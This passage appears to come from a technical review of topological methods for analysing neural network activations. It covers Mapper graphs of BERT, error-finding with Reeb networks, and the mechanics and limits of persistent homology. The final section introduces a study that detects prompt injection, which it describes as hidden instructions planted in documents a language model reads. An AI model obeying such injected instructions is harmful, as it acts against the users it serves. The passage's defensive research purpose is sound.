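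More seriously, step 3 removes the most informative variants. If a node is described as being about time, and a variant that still refers to time moves far from the node, the description is incomplete. The consistency score doesn't reflect this, because the variant is removed before GPT-4o writes the second description. Reporting the share of variants that leave the node would be a simple improvement.

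### "Since", "about" and "to"

In their case studies, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the preposition roles and used the same Mapper settings as *TopoBERT*. They tracked the word "since", which can refer to time ("since Monday") or give a reason ("since you asked"). In layer 1, the two uses share nodes. By layer 6 they lie towards opposite ends of a path, and in layer 12 they are in separate components, along with other words with the same labels. The description of the layer 6 path had a consistency score of 0.8. The graphs clearly show the network separating the two meanings, although the fine-tuning labels also distinguish them.

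Other examples resemble those from TopoAct. In layer 5, "as" in comparisons ("twice as much") and "as" for a role ("as a nurse") form two components. In layer 4, "my", "your", "our", "her", "his" and "their" share a component that branches into separate nodes for each word. In the last layer, a path of nodes containing "to" runs from the label "Goal" to the label "Organization", passing through sentences about education. The path's description scored 0.86, and the team suggests that more training examples of "to" in educational settings might help the model distinguish the two labels. They did not test this by retraining the model.

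Trajectories are closer to an experiment because they show which edits move a vector. For "about", GPT-4o wrote 13 intermediate sentences between two examples, and the software placed each one on the graph using the nearest original vector. The word moved to another component when "20 minutes" changed to "the car repair", which is where "about" stops meaning "approximately". It moved again when "some thoughts" changed to "doubts", which is where the object of "about" becomes the cause of a feeling.

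A trajectory can also show that a description is wrong. In the first version of *Explainable Mapper*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2025) studied two unconnected groups of "until". GPT-4o suggested that precise times distinguished the groups, but two sentences with precise times were on the wrong side of the gap for that explanation. The team noticed that "until" came early in the sentences on one side and late in those on the other. The final version has a different trajectory for "until", in which the phrase "have to" first appears where the trajectory crosses between groups. Several things change along each trajectory, so neither isolates the cause. Pairs of sentences that differ only in the position of "until", or only in "have to", would distinguish between the two explanations.

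### Other encoders and other settings

The supplement extends the comparison to BERT-Tiny, RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft model with 86 million parameters. Yan and colleagues give the example of "from", which can introduce a giver or a place of departure. BERT-Tiny mixes these two uses, while in RoBERTa each use has its own component. In DeBERTa and BERT-base, the giver uses are part of a larger group with "my", "their" and "your".

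The number of intervals affects such comparisons. In graphs built from the same BERT-base activation vectors, three roles ("SocialRel", "Originator" and "Agent") share a component at 20 intervals. At 50, "Originator" separates from the other two, and at 80 all three are nearly separate. The descriptions of the highlighted components also shift, from origin to social relations to ownership. Whether BERT separates these roles therefore depends on the number of intervals. The supplement uses 50 intervals for every model it compares, which is sensible, but 50 intervals may not be equally fine for each model.

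The team also compared the original BERT-base and ModernBERT, a redesign from late 2024, without fine-tuning, on 27,504 words from the World Factbook. In the last layer, BERT-base's graph has a component of "economic", "economy" and "GDP", while ModernBERT's has one large component that includes "economy", "GDP", "tourism", "agriculture" and other words. The team suggests that ModernBERT may connect topics more broadly and BERT-base may preserve finer distinctions.

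Clustering could also explain the difference. For each layer, the team set the joining distance at the median distance from a word to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Half of the words then have fewer than five neighbours within that distance, and DBSCAN may discard many of them as outliers. The remaining words can form a very fragmented graph. The BERT-base graphs average 823 nodes in 487 components, or fewer than two nodes per component. A modest change in the joining distance could merge many of these components, so the comparison needs a range of distances to support firm conclusions about the models.

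### Six experts and 26 descriptions

Yan and colleagues tested the system with six researchers in language processing and related fields, none of whom had used Mapper before. In 90-minute sessions, the researchers explored the BERT-base graphs of the Factbook and assessed GPT-4o's descriptions in 26 cases. They confirmed 19, rejected three, could not decide on two and did not state a judgement on the other two.

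The supplement lists every case, and sorting them by element gives a less even picture than the total.

| Element described | Cases | Confirmed | Rejected | Undecided | No judgement stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes and components | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Edges and paths | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Mapper adds edges and paths to ordinary clustering, but the experts confirmed fewer than half of the edge and path descriptions. Nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but one participant gave a plausible reason for the difficulty. To check the description of a long path, she would have had to look for evidence in one node after another.

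Experts also agreed with GPT-4o's descriptions more often when they had no specific interpretation of their own. They confirmed four of the seven descriptions where they already had a concrete hypothesis, and 15 of the other 19. This could mean that GPT-4o is most useful where people have no idea what a node contains, or that a fluent description is hard to reject without an alternative. Mixing in descriptions of other nodes without telling the experts would distinguish these explanations.

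One of the rejected descriptions had a consistency score of 0.92. The expert was comparing two components containing the word "resources" and thought the first was about island countries and the second about countries on land. GPT-4o described the first using "abundance or lack" and the second using "scarcity". He found these descriptions almost indistinguishable and called the high score misleading. When he reread the sentences, he found island countries in the second component as well, so his own interpretation was also incomplete.

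### What a stable description establishes

The consistency score measures whether GPT-4o writes similar summaries of similar sentences. Yan's team says this is a measure of robustness, not correctness. One of the experts pointed out that even as a measure of robustness, it lacks a baseline. Two 50-word summaries of preposition use, written from the same prompt, will probably have a high cosine similarity whatever the node contains. To interpret scores of 0.83 or 0.92, the team could group random tokens from the same corpus into artificial nodes and run them through the same steps.

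A better test of a description is whether someone who has read only it can predict which unseen sentences belong to the node. The predictions could be checked against the network's vectors. A vague description such as "economic context" would do badly on this test in the Factbook, as would one that fits the original sentences only by coincidence.

The edits can show that the network responds to the property itself only if they change that property and nothing else. For "since", an editor could switch the meaning from time to reason while keeping the sentence length and the word's position the same. If the vector then moves to the other group in most pairs, the two uses differ inside the network. The current verification mostly does the opposite, because its rephrasings preserve the meaning and the software discards variants that move too far.

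Even a successful test of this kind would not show that the network uses the difference, because later layers may ignore it. To check this, an experimenter would have to change the vector inside the network, for example by replacing the vector of a temporal "since" with that of a causal one, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

### From BERT to generative models

The models in these studies are small by current standards. BERT-Tiny has 4.4 million parameters, BERT-base has 110 million, and RoBERTa-Large, which Rair and colleagues used on offensive tweets, has about 355 million. All are encoders, which read a whole text at once and produce a vector for every token. Generative models such as GPT and Llama are decoders, which produce text one token at a time. Yan and colleagues leave decoders to future work, but researchers using persistent homology have already begun to study large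 language models.

In a decoder, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a Mapper graph may not separate a word's meanings as it does in BERT. For example, "in" has exactly the same vector at every layer in "They met in March" and "They met in Paris". The split between time and place that Rathore's team found in BERT could appear at "in" only if the preceding words already indicated the meaning. Otherwise, an analyst would have to look for it at "March" and "Paris", or at a later token.

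The same property would distort the verification step. Replacing a word after the bracketed token cannot change that token's vector, so the variant would count as perfectly stable whatever the new word meant. The analyst would have to edit words before the token or collect vectors from the end of the phrase or sentence. If the vectors came from the end of a sentence, each point would represent the whole sentence, and the graph would be suited to different questions than a graph of prepositions.

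## Finding ambiguous inputs and errors with Mapper

Developers can use Mapper to look for inputs that a model gets wrong or that people disagree about. One way is to colour the graph twice, once by label and once by the model's prediction. If a node has one colour by prediction but several by label, the model gives the same answer to similar inputs that people labelled differently. The model may be wrong about some of them, some labels may be wrong, or the inputs may have no clear answer. If the labels in a node agree but the predictions vary, the model treats similar inputs inconsistently.

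Colouring does not change the graph's nodes or edges. An analyst can also build the graph from the predictions by using the predicted probabilities as lenses. Inputs with very different probabilities then cannot share a node, so it is to be expected that most nodes hold a single prediction. The positions of the errors and true labels in the graph are still informative.

### Tweets that divided their annotators

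Rair and colleagues used the colouring method on MD-Offense, a set of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US presidential election and racial justice. Five American annotators judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority decided its label. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on training tweets with all levels of agreement, then built separate graphs for the test tweets on which three, four and all five annotators agreed.

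They score the graphs with three measures. Component purity is the share of points in a connected piece of the graph that have the piece's most common label $c$:

$$CP = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{x \in X_i} [y_x = c]}{\sum_i |X_i|}$$

where $X_i$ is the set of points in node $i$, and the bracket is 1 if point $x$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. A tweet counts once for every node that contains it. Suppose one node holds four offensive tweets and shares one of them with a second node, which also holds two inoffensive tweets. The purity is 5/7, or 71%, although only four of the six tweets (67%) are offensive. Unlike the node purity of Purvine and colleagues, this measure takes proportions into account.

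Edge agreement is the share of edges that join two nodes with the same majority label. Majority match is the share of components in which the most common prediction is also the most common true label. The component figures below are averages over six lenses.

| | 3 of 5 agree | 4 of 5 agree | All 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tweets | 856 | 909 | 1,292 |
| Offensive tweets | 45.1% | 39.6% | 21.1% |
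| Model accuracy | 61.5% | 82.2% | 95.4% |
| Components at least 90% pure by prediction | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Components at least 90% pure by true label | 31.5% | 54.8% | 81.8% |
| Majority match | 77.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

Rair's team concludes that the model classifies whole regions of activation space together and makes confident predictions where people disagree. In the graph of the tweets that annotators disagreed on most, with the first principal component as the lens, predictions change gradually from inoffensive to offensive in only one region. The team also quotes three tweets from components with mixed labels. Annotators split three to two on each, and the majority labeled two of them offensive, but the model classified all three as inoffensive with 96 to 97% confidence.

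### How pure a component would be anyway

The high purity by prediction is not very surprising, because the model's final classification step takes these same vectors as input, and small changes in a vector usually change the output only slightly. Neighbours should therefore share a prediction unless they lie close to the boundary between the classes. Fine-tuning moves most vectors away from that boundary, and HDBSCAN probably excludes some of the vectors still near it from the graph, as Rair's team also suspects.

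Purity by true label also needs a baseline, because small components are often pure by chance. This is especially true in the clearest set, where fewer tweets are offensive. If a share $q$ of the tweets is offensive, two random tweets have the same label with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The table gives the chance that a component of random tweets is at least 90% pure.

| Tweets in the component | 3 of 5 agree | 4 of 5 agree | All 5 agree |
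|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 52% | 67% |
| 3 | 26% | 28% | 50% |
| 5 | 7% | 9% | 31% |
| 10 | 3% | 5% | 34% |

The last figure rises slightly because ten tweets can include one exception and still be 90% pure. The observed difference between the clearest and most divided tweets is about 50 percentage points. Even random components of the sizes in the table would produce a difference of 16 to 32 points.

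Model accuracy can account for most of the rest. Suppose three tweets share a prediction and the model's errors are scattered at random. Their true labels agree if the model is right about all three or wrong about all three, which has probability $a^3 + (1-a)^3$ at accuracy $a$. For the three levels of agreement, this gives 29, 56 and 87%, compared with the observed 31.5, 54.8 and 81.8%. The close match is partly luck, since real components vary in size and pairs would give 53, 71 and 91%. But the fall in label purity could simply reflect the fall in accuracy. To test whether the errors are concentrated in particular regions, the team could keep the graph and predictions fixed, shuffle the errors among tweets with the same prediction, and compare the purity scores.

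The percentages also give every component equal weight, so a pair of tweets counts as much as a component of hundreds. For the most divided tweets, the smallest component counts that fit the published percentages are 7 with the eccentricity lens and 40 with the first principal component. With so few components for more than 600 tweets, some must be large. Weighting components by size, or publishing their sizes, would make the percentages much easier to interpret.

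The formula for the majority match covers all components, but the table for individual lenses describes it as a score for pure components only, and the numbers fit that description. With vector length as the lens, for example, 15.4% of the components for the most divided tweets are pure by label, and the majority match is 50%. These figures would result if two of thirteen components were pure and the model matched the label in one of the two. The average of 77.7% therefore seems to cover only a few components per lens and to exclude the mixed ones, which matter most in a study of ambiguity.

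Edge agreement has a high baseline because joined nodes share points. For example, if labels were assigned at random to the most divided tweets, two nodes of three tweets each with two in common would have the same majority label about 75% of the time. Nodes with no tweets in common would agree about half the time. Rair's team found that fine-tuning raised edge agreement for every lens, with the smallest gains for the most divided tweets. These gains are more useful than the scores themselves, although fine-tuning can also change how many points the nodes share.

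The study shows how a model treats tweets already known to be ambiguous. It does not use Mapper to find them, because the team sorted the tweets by agreement before building any graph. A direct test would put all 3,057 test tweets in one graph and check whether the low-agreement tweets are concentrated in certain nodes. It should then compare those nodes with the tweets the model is least confident about, since confidence is available without a graph.

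### Other lenses and other models

Label purity rises with annotator agreement for all six lenses, and purity by prediction never falls below 93.3%, so the result is unlikely to depend on one particular lens. However, all these graphs use the same clustering method and the same vectors, so the clustering or the model's accuracy could still contribute to the result.

Repeating the analysis with five other fine-tuned models is a stronger check, and the results are less uniform. The table gives the share of components in which at least 90% of the points have the same predicted label.

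| Model | 3 of 5 agree | 4 of 5 agree | All 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.4% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| MiniLM | 83.3% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| E5-Base | 78.3% | 80.8% | 91.1% |
| DistilBERT | 62.8% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| BERT-Base | 59.2% | 54.2% | 68.6% |

Rair and colleagues describe purity by prediction as near-perfect in the other models too, but the figures for DistilBERT and BERT-Base do not fit that description. In all six models, the gap between purity by prediction and purity by label is widest for the most divided tweets, which is unsurprising because accuracy is lowest there.

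The models differ in purity by prediction even though all six have similar accuracy on the most divided tweets, between 60.0 and 61.5%. Collecting vectors just before the classifier therefore does not guarantee high purity. BERT-Base's vectors may form a continuous bridge between the two classes, or the Mapper settings may suit RoBERTa-Large better.

The silhouette score, an ordinary measure of class separation, does not explain the difference. It compares each point's distance to its own class with its distance to the other class. On the two less clear sets, BERT-Base scores slightly higher than MiniLM, although its components are much less pure. Building both models' graphs over a range of settings would help show whether Mapper has found a real difference between them.

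### Reeb networks built from predictions

Using predictions as lenses is difficult when there are many classes. With ten classes and ten intervals per class, ordinary Mapper divides the possible predictions into 10 billion boxes, and almost all of them are empty. Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, avoid the fixed grid by repeatedly cutting the data in two. They call the result a Reeb network, because it approximates a version of the Reeb graph for several functions at once. The algorithm works as follows:

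1. Link each input to its nearest neighbours by activation vector. For images, the team uses five neighbours and cosine similarity. Some data sets, such as products that people buy together, already come with links.
2. Smooth the predicted probabilities along the links, then rescale each class to run from 0 to 1.
3. Within a connected group of inputs, find the class whose smoothed value varies most. Cut its range in half, with a small overlap of typically 1%.
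4. Split each half into the pieces that the links hold together. Return any piece that is still too large to step 3. For images, the limit is 25 members.
5. Merge pieces of five or fewer inputs with a close neighbour. Make each remaining piece a node, and join nodes that share an input.
6. Add extra edges between nearby nodes until every component has more than five nodes.

The smoothing in step 2 repeats the calculation

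$$P^{(i+1)} = (1-\alpha)P + \alpha D^{-1}A\,P^{(i)}$$

five or ten times. Here $P$ holds the original predictions, $A$ records the links, and $D$ the number of links of each input. With $\alpha = 0.5$, as in all the experiments, each input's new values are half its own original prediction and half the average of its neighbours' current values.

The extra edges in step 6 make the picture easier to read, but they join nodes that share no inputs. A path through a Reeb network may therefore connect nodes that would be in separate pieces of an ordinary Mapper graph.

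Liu and colleagues also use the network to estimate where the model is wrong. They spread the known labels of the training inputs in the same way, along the original links inside each node and the extra edges between nodes. The estimated error is one minus the share of the spread labels that supports the model's prediction. If the model predicts "gas pump" for an image that receives 30% "gas pump" and 70% "cassette player" from the training images around it, the estimated error is 0.7.

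### Cars labelled as cassette players

The team's main image example uses Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and a pretrained ResNet-50 whose last layer they retrained for those classes. In the part of the graph dominated by gas pumps, they found seven images labeled "cassette player" that showed cars. They guess that the pictures came from sale listings that mentioned a cassette player.

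A list of the model's mistakes would not have revealed the whole group. When the team retrained the last layer 100 times, the resulting networks misclassified only 1.3 of the seven images on average. Yet in all 100 networks, at least four of the seven lay close together in one component, next to images from another class, and in 74 networks all seven did. None of 10,000 randomly chosen groups of seven images met the same criteria.

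These checks are weaker than they look. The links between images come from a layer that the retraining did not change, so each image has essentially the same neighbours in all 100 networks. Comparing against random images is also an easy test, since seven similar pictures of cars should be close together in almost any map. It would be more useful to know how many correctly labelled groups also meet the criteria, because an analyst would have to look through those too.

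Models can also confuse categories that overlap by definition. In a network of 39,747 electronic products from Amazon, predictions for "Routers" mixed with those for "Networking Products", and predictions for "Data Storage" mixed with those for "Computer Components". The mixed regions included modems, wireless access points and internal hard drives, which could reasonably belong in either category. A second model had the same difficulty, so the team recommends better categories rather than a better algorithm. An ordinary table of errors could show which categories the models confuse, but the network also makes it easy to see which products they confuse.

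The method also works on large data sets. The team compared AlexNet with ResNet-50 on 1.33 million ImageNet images, using 2,000 lenses, one for each class in each model. Building the graph took a little over seven hours. For screwdrivers, the graph separated images that both models recognised from those that only ResNet-50 handled well, such as images showing only the tip or part of the handle. The team chose which classes to display, so these examples do not show how often the groups make sense.

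Chest X-rays provide the best test because the team could check its results against experts' labels. A program had derived the original labels from radiologists' written reports, and many were wrong. Experts had relabeled 810 test images, and they disagreed with the original label of "normal" or "abnormal" in 222 cases.

The team flagged an image when the estimated error differed by more than 0.5 from the error implied by its original label. Of the 265 flagged images, the experts' labels confirmed that 138 were mislabeled. A random selection of 265 would have contained about 73 mislabeled images. The method is therefore useful for deciding which labels to check first, but nearly half of the flagged labels were correct, and it missed 84 wrong ones.

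Other groups have adapted Mapper to predictions. *Machine Learning Model Explanation Apparatus and Methods*, a patent from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a cover designed for model outputs that avoids some of Mapper's limits on scale. Arendt, Broussard and colleagues build a graph from a classifier of clothing pictures and use stable paths through it to explain how groups of images are related. They aim more to explain than to find errors.

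### Grouping mistakes by kind

A model is easier to correct if its mistakes fall into a few recognisable kinds. In *Fibres of Failure*, Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018) look for such kinds by using the size of the error as a Mapper lens. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, and it reached 99.05% accuracy. When they randomly flipped a quarter of the pixels in each test image, accuracy fell to about 40%.

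Each point in their graphs combines one image's activations from three layers, 9,472 numbers in total. The images are a mixture of clean and noisy digits. They used as lenses the first principal component, the probability of the predicted digit, the probability of the true digit (which measures the error), and the true digit. An algorithm then divided each graph into tightly connected groups with similar errors. They kept groups of at least 15 images on which the network did worse than on clean digits, which left 37 to 41 groups per graph.

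Three of these groups contained fives that the network mostly misclassified as eights. It also assigned some probability to 5 in one group, and to 2 or 3 in the other two. Units that normally responded to fives were often inactive. The two clearest examples were inactive in 82% and 92% of the images in one group. Some units associated with eights responded where noise had closed the open curves of a 5. These patterns give a plausible explanation for the errors that a list of misclassified fives would not have provided.

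The team also used the groups to correct the network's answers. It trained a simple classifier to recognise each group from the activations. When a new image resembled a group, the program replaced the network's answer with that group's true digit. On images with new noise, accuracy rose from 41.14% to 59.57% when the classifier was logistic regression and to 60.47% when it was a linear support vector machine.

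However, these images were the same 10,000 test digits with a different pattern of noise. Most of the digits and their true labels had already contributed to the groups. Digits the team had not used before would give a fairer estimate of the gain.

*Fibers of Failure* (Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues, 2020), an expanded version of the study, adds a network that predicts how much electricity a steel furnace will use for each batch. Here the points are measurements of the batches, not activations. The corrections reduced the spread of the errors by only 121 kilowatt-hours per batch, which the team considers within measurement noise. But two of the seven raw materials stood out in the groups with the largest errors, so the engineers learned where to improve the model.

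### Comparison with simpler methods

The easiest way to predict a model's errors is to use its own confidence. Liu and colleagues compare confidence with their error estimates using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct case. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Reeb network | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions, artificial spiral of 1,000 points | 0.95 | 0.87 |
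| Wrong predictions, mutations in the BRCA1 gene | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Wrong labels, chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The Reeb network has an advantage in all three comparisons because it also uses the labels of nearby training inputs. A fairer comparison would be with a method that spreads the same labels over the original links between neighbours, without building a Reeb network. If that method did equally well, the network's results would be due to the neighbours rather than the topology. The paper does not report this test, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can give similar error estimates. They argue that a map makes the estimates easier to understand and check.

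The BRCA1 result may also be too favourable. The records come from the ClinVar database and use two versions of the human reference genome. ClinVar often lists the same mutation once for each version, so with a random split into training and test halves, many test mutations may have had a near-identical copy with a known label in the training half.

Liu's team also tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects a prediction. Ranking the Imagenette training images took almost four hours, compared with about a minute for the Reeb network. The 30 most suspicious "cassette players" from each method looked similarly confusing, but the paper does not report how many had wrong labels.

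For the noisy digits, the obvious alternatives are to train the network on noisy images or to train a single classifier to predict the digit from the activations. Both would use the same labelled images as the group-based correction, about 8,000 noisy ones for each graph. Carlsson and colleagues report no comparison with either, so it is unclear whether sorting the mistakes into about 40 groups improved accuracy more than training on those labels would have.

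## How persistent homology measures the shape of activations

Persistent homology starts from a table of distances between points. Unlike Mapper, it needs no lens or intervals, and it goes through every distance at which points could be joined, in turn, instead of using just one. The analyst still has to choose which activation vectors to collect and how to measure the distance between them.

### The Vietoris–Rips complex

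At scale $\varepsilon$, the Vietoris–Rips complex has an edge between any two points at most $\varepsilon$ apart and a filled triangle for any three points whose pairwise distances are all at most $\varepsilon$. Four such points give a solid tetrahedron, and so on. In general, a set $\sigma$ of points belongs to the complex if

$$\max_{x,y\in\sigma}\lVert x-y\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

Raising $\varepsilon$ only adds pieces, so each complex contains all the earlier ones. This makes it possible to follow a particular loop from one scale to the next.

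The hour marks on a 12-hour clock face of radius 1 illustrate the process. The distance between two marks $k$ hours apart is $2\sin(15^\circ k)$, so the complex changes at only a few scales.

| Scale reached | Edges | Triangles | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.518 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.000 | 24 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 | 36 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.732 | 48 | 76 | 1 | 0 |

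At a distance threshold of 0.518, every mark joins its two neighbours, which merges the 12 components into one and closes the ring. At 1, marks two hours apart also join, and the complex becomes a band of thin triangles around the edge of the clock face, with the middle still open. The loop ends at 1.732, when the marks at 12, 4 and 8 form a triangle over the centre.

The number of loops at a given scale is

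$$\beta_1 = E - V + \beta_0 - r$$

where $E$ is the number of edges, $V$ the number of points and $\beta_0$ the number of components. The first three terms count the independent closed circuits in the graph, and $r$ is the number of those circuits that the triangles fill. At scale 1 there are $24 - 12 + 1 = 13$ circuits, and the 12 triangles fill one each, which leaves one loop. At 1.732 there are 37 circuits, and the 76 triangles fill all of them.

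Software adds the edges and triangles in order of scale. Each new edge either merges two components or closes a loop. Each new triangle either fills a loop or is redundant, and redundant triangles can enclose a void. If a triangle could end more than one loop, the convention is to end the one that formed most recently.

The complex can differ from the shape it approximates. At scales between 1.732 and 1.932, the complex built on the clock face has three voids, although a circle has none. Reports of voids in activations therefore deserve some caution.

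### Reading a persistence diagram

A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point $(b, d)$, where $b$ is its scale of birth and $d$ is its scale of death. The clock face gives eleven components at (0, 0.518) and one loop at (0.518, 1.732). The twelfth component never dies, and most software leaves it out. A barcode shows the same information by drawing each feature as a horizontal bar from $b$ to $d$.

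The difference $d - b$ is the feature's persistence, which is 1.214 for the loop here. By convention, analysts usually treat features far above the diagonal as structure and those close to it as noise, but how long a loop lasts also depends on how evenly the points cover it. An example in *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, a blog post about language models, uses 20 unevenly spaced points on a circle of the same size. The loop starts at 0.85, when the scale reaches the widest gap between neighboring points, and ends at 1.79. With even spacing, it would have started at 0.31.

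A single stray point can distort the result more. A point added at the centre of the clock face is exactly 1 away from every mark, so at scale 1 it forms a triangle with each pair of neighbouring marks, and these triangles fill the ring. The loop's persistence drops from 1.214 to 0.482.

### Comparing two diagrams

To compare two layers, or two stages of training, one can pair the points of one diagram with the points of the other. Any point may instead pair with the diagonal, which amounts to deleting it. The bottleneck distance is the largest move in the best pairing. The Wasserstein distance adds up all the moves:

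$$W_q(D,D')=\min_{\gamma}\Big(\sum_{x}\lVert x-\gamma(x)\rVert^{q}\Big)^{1/q}$$

where $\gamma$ runs over the possible pairings. Only the largest change affects the bottleneck distance, while hundreds of tiny changes can add up to a large Wasserstein distance.

By a stability theorem, if no point of the cloud moves by more than $\delta$, the bottleneck distance between the old and new diagrams is at most $2\delta$. A feature can disappear only if this distance is at least half its persistence, so the clock's loop is certain to survive if no mark moves by more than 0.30. The theorem doesn't cover added points, which is why the stray point at the centre can distort the diagram so much.

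Most statistical methods need a fixed number of inputs, and diagrams vary in how many points they have. *HalluZig* (2026), a method for detecting when a language model makes things up, lists the usual ways to turn a diagram into a vector. A persistence image blurs the points into a heat map on a grid, and a Betti curve gives the number of features alive at each scale. Persistence entropy is a single number that measures how evenly the total length is shared among the bars. If bar $k$ accounts for a share $s_k$ of the total, the entropy is

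$$\sum_k s_k\log\frac{1}{s_k}$$

It is highest when all bars are equally long. The clock's eleven equal components give $\log 11 \approx 2.40$, the maximum for eleven bars.

### Components are single-linkage clusters

Single-linkage clustering starts with each point as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. The merge distances are exactly the scales at which components die. *TIPS* describes them as the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the points.

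So an analyst could get the same information about components from an ordinary clustering program. Persistent homology adds information about loops and voids. For example, twelve points spaced 0.518 apart along a straight line have the same record of components as the clock face, but they have no loop.

HOLE, the method of Athreya and Rosen, tracks only connected components, so its finding that classes separate in the last layers of a vision transformer is about single-linkage clusters under cosine distance. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that tracking components is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, but argue that persistence shows how significant each merge is and that the stability theorem protects it against small disturbances.

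The theorem limits how much the merge distances change when the vectors move slightly, but it doesn't limit changes in which images are grouped together. The paper's two scores, purity and homogeneity, depend on that grouping. For example, if one image's vector lies between the cat cluster and the dog cluster, moving it slightly can join the two clusters at the chosen scale, even though every merge distance hardly changes. The better evidence for stability is that the last layer had nine or ten sizeable clusters for the ten classes in each of ten different samples of images.

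HOLE also gives sensible results on text. In the final layer of a BERT model trained to recognise names, tokens for people, organisations and places form compact groups. Athreya and Rosen had not seen a case where loops helped to interpret a classifier. They present their linked displays as the main advance over a plain clustering tree.

### Cost and subsampling

A cloud of $n$ points has about $n^2/2$ pairwise distances and, at large scales, about $n^3/6$ triangles. For 4,096 vectors, that is 8.4 million distances and 11 billion triangles. One of Rathore's clouds of 300,000 vectors would have 4.5 quadrillion triangles. According to *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023), the worst-case running time for finding loops grows as the sixth power of $n$, so doubling the number of points could make the computation take 64 times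 as long. Programs such as Ripser run much faster than this in practice, but a cloud of 300,000 points is still far too large for them.

Researchers therefore draw random subsamples of a few hundred or a few thousand vectors, but thinning a cloud changes its diagram. If only the even hours remain on the clock face, the loop lasts from 1 to 1.732, and its persistence falls from 1.214 to 0.732. If only the 12, the 4 and the 8 remain, there is no loop. Diagrams are comparable only if their clouds have the same number of points, and a small loop may need more points than the analyst can process.

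### How noise hides loops in many dimensions

Damrich's team tested how well persistent homology finds a known loop. They placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in a space of up to 50 dimensions and added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. Their score was the difference in persistence between the two most persistent loops, divided by the larger persistence. They set the score to zero if every loop died at less than 1.25 times the scale at which it was born.

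In 50 dimensions, the score for straight-line distance reached zero at a noise level of about 0.2. With the noise fixed at 0.25, the loop was undetectable at about 30 dimensions and above. In both cases, detection failed when the typical length of a noise vector, $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, was about 1.4 times the radius of the circle.

The average squared distance between two noisy points explains the failure:

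$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (x_i+\epsilon_i)-(x_j+\epsilon_j)\rVert^2=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+2\sigma^2 d$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $d = 50$, the noise adds 6.25 to every squared distance. Two points at the same place on the circle end up about 2.5 apart, and two points on opposite sides end up 3.2 apart instead of 2. A loop that would have lasted from nearly 0 to 1.73 now lasts only from about 2.5 to 3.0. Individual distances vary by about 0.25 by chance, so the real loop can't be distinguished from accidental ones.

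In two dimensions, noise pushes points into the middle of the circle, so the hole fills early. In 50 dimensions, the middle stays empty, but persistent homology can no longer detect the hole from the distances between points.

UMAP and t-SNE drew a clear ring from the same noisy circle, which persistent homology did not recover clearly. Both rely on which points are neighbours, and noise changes this less than it changes the distances between points. Damrich and colleagues borrowed this idea by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, measuring distances along the resulting graph, and applying persistent homology to those distances.

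Shortest paths on the graph helped only a little, probably because one stray link across the circle creates a shortcut. The team recommends distances based on random walks, which take all the links into account. The basic form of effective resistance is

$$\tilde d_{ij}=\frac{H_{ij}+H_{ji}}{\mathrm{vol}(G)}$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the average number of steps a random walker needs to get from $i$ to $j$, and $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is the sum of the numbers of links at all the points. Two points are close if many routes connect them, so a single stray link hardly matters. (In large graphs this version mostly reflects how many links each point has, and the team uses a corrected one.) Diffusion distance, their other recommendation, compares where walkers from the two points end up after a fixed number of steps.

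Effective resistance and diffusion distance both found the circle at noise levels where straight-line distance failed, and they did better on most of the other artificial shapes. On a torus, however, effective resistance only matched straight-line distance, and diffusion distance did worse until the team sampled more points. On six sets of gene-expression data with known biological cycles, these two random-walk distances scored best. In data on the malaria parasite, they recovered both of its cycles with scores above 0.9.

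These results slightly overstate how well every method works, because the team reports results from the best settings for each data set, and choosing those settings required knowing the right answer. The team also found some long-lived loops in the real data that were probably errors. They suggest using the method on neural network activations but do not try it.

Cosine distance removes differences in length, which can be useful, but it does not remove noise. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ satisfy $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $1-\cos\theta$ is their cosine distance, so noise that makes the straight-line distances between such vectors alike does the same to their cosine distances. This weakens one of Athreya and Rosen's reasons for preferring cosine distance, which is that straight-line distances become alike in many dimensions.

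### Adversarial inputs to language models

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) used persistent homology to compare normal and manipulated inputs in six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In most experiments the manipulation was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads on a user's behalf. The data set had just over 62,000 clean and poisoned inputs. Each input was represented by one point at each layer, the activation vector of its last token.

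For each layer studied, the team drew 64 subsamples of clean vectors and 64 of poisoned ones, each containing 4,096 vectors. They computed persistence diagrams of the components and loops in each subsample, then reduced the diagrams to 41 numbers, such as the average death scale, the number of loops and the entropy.

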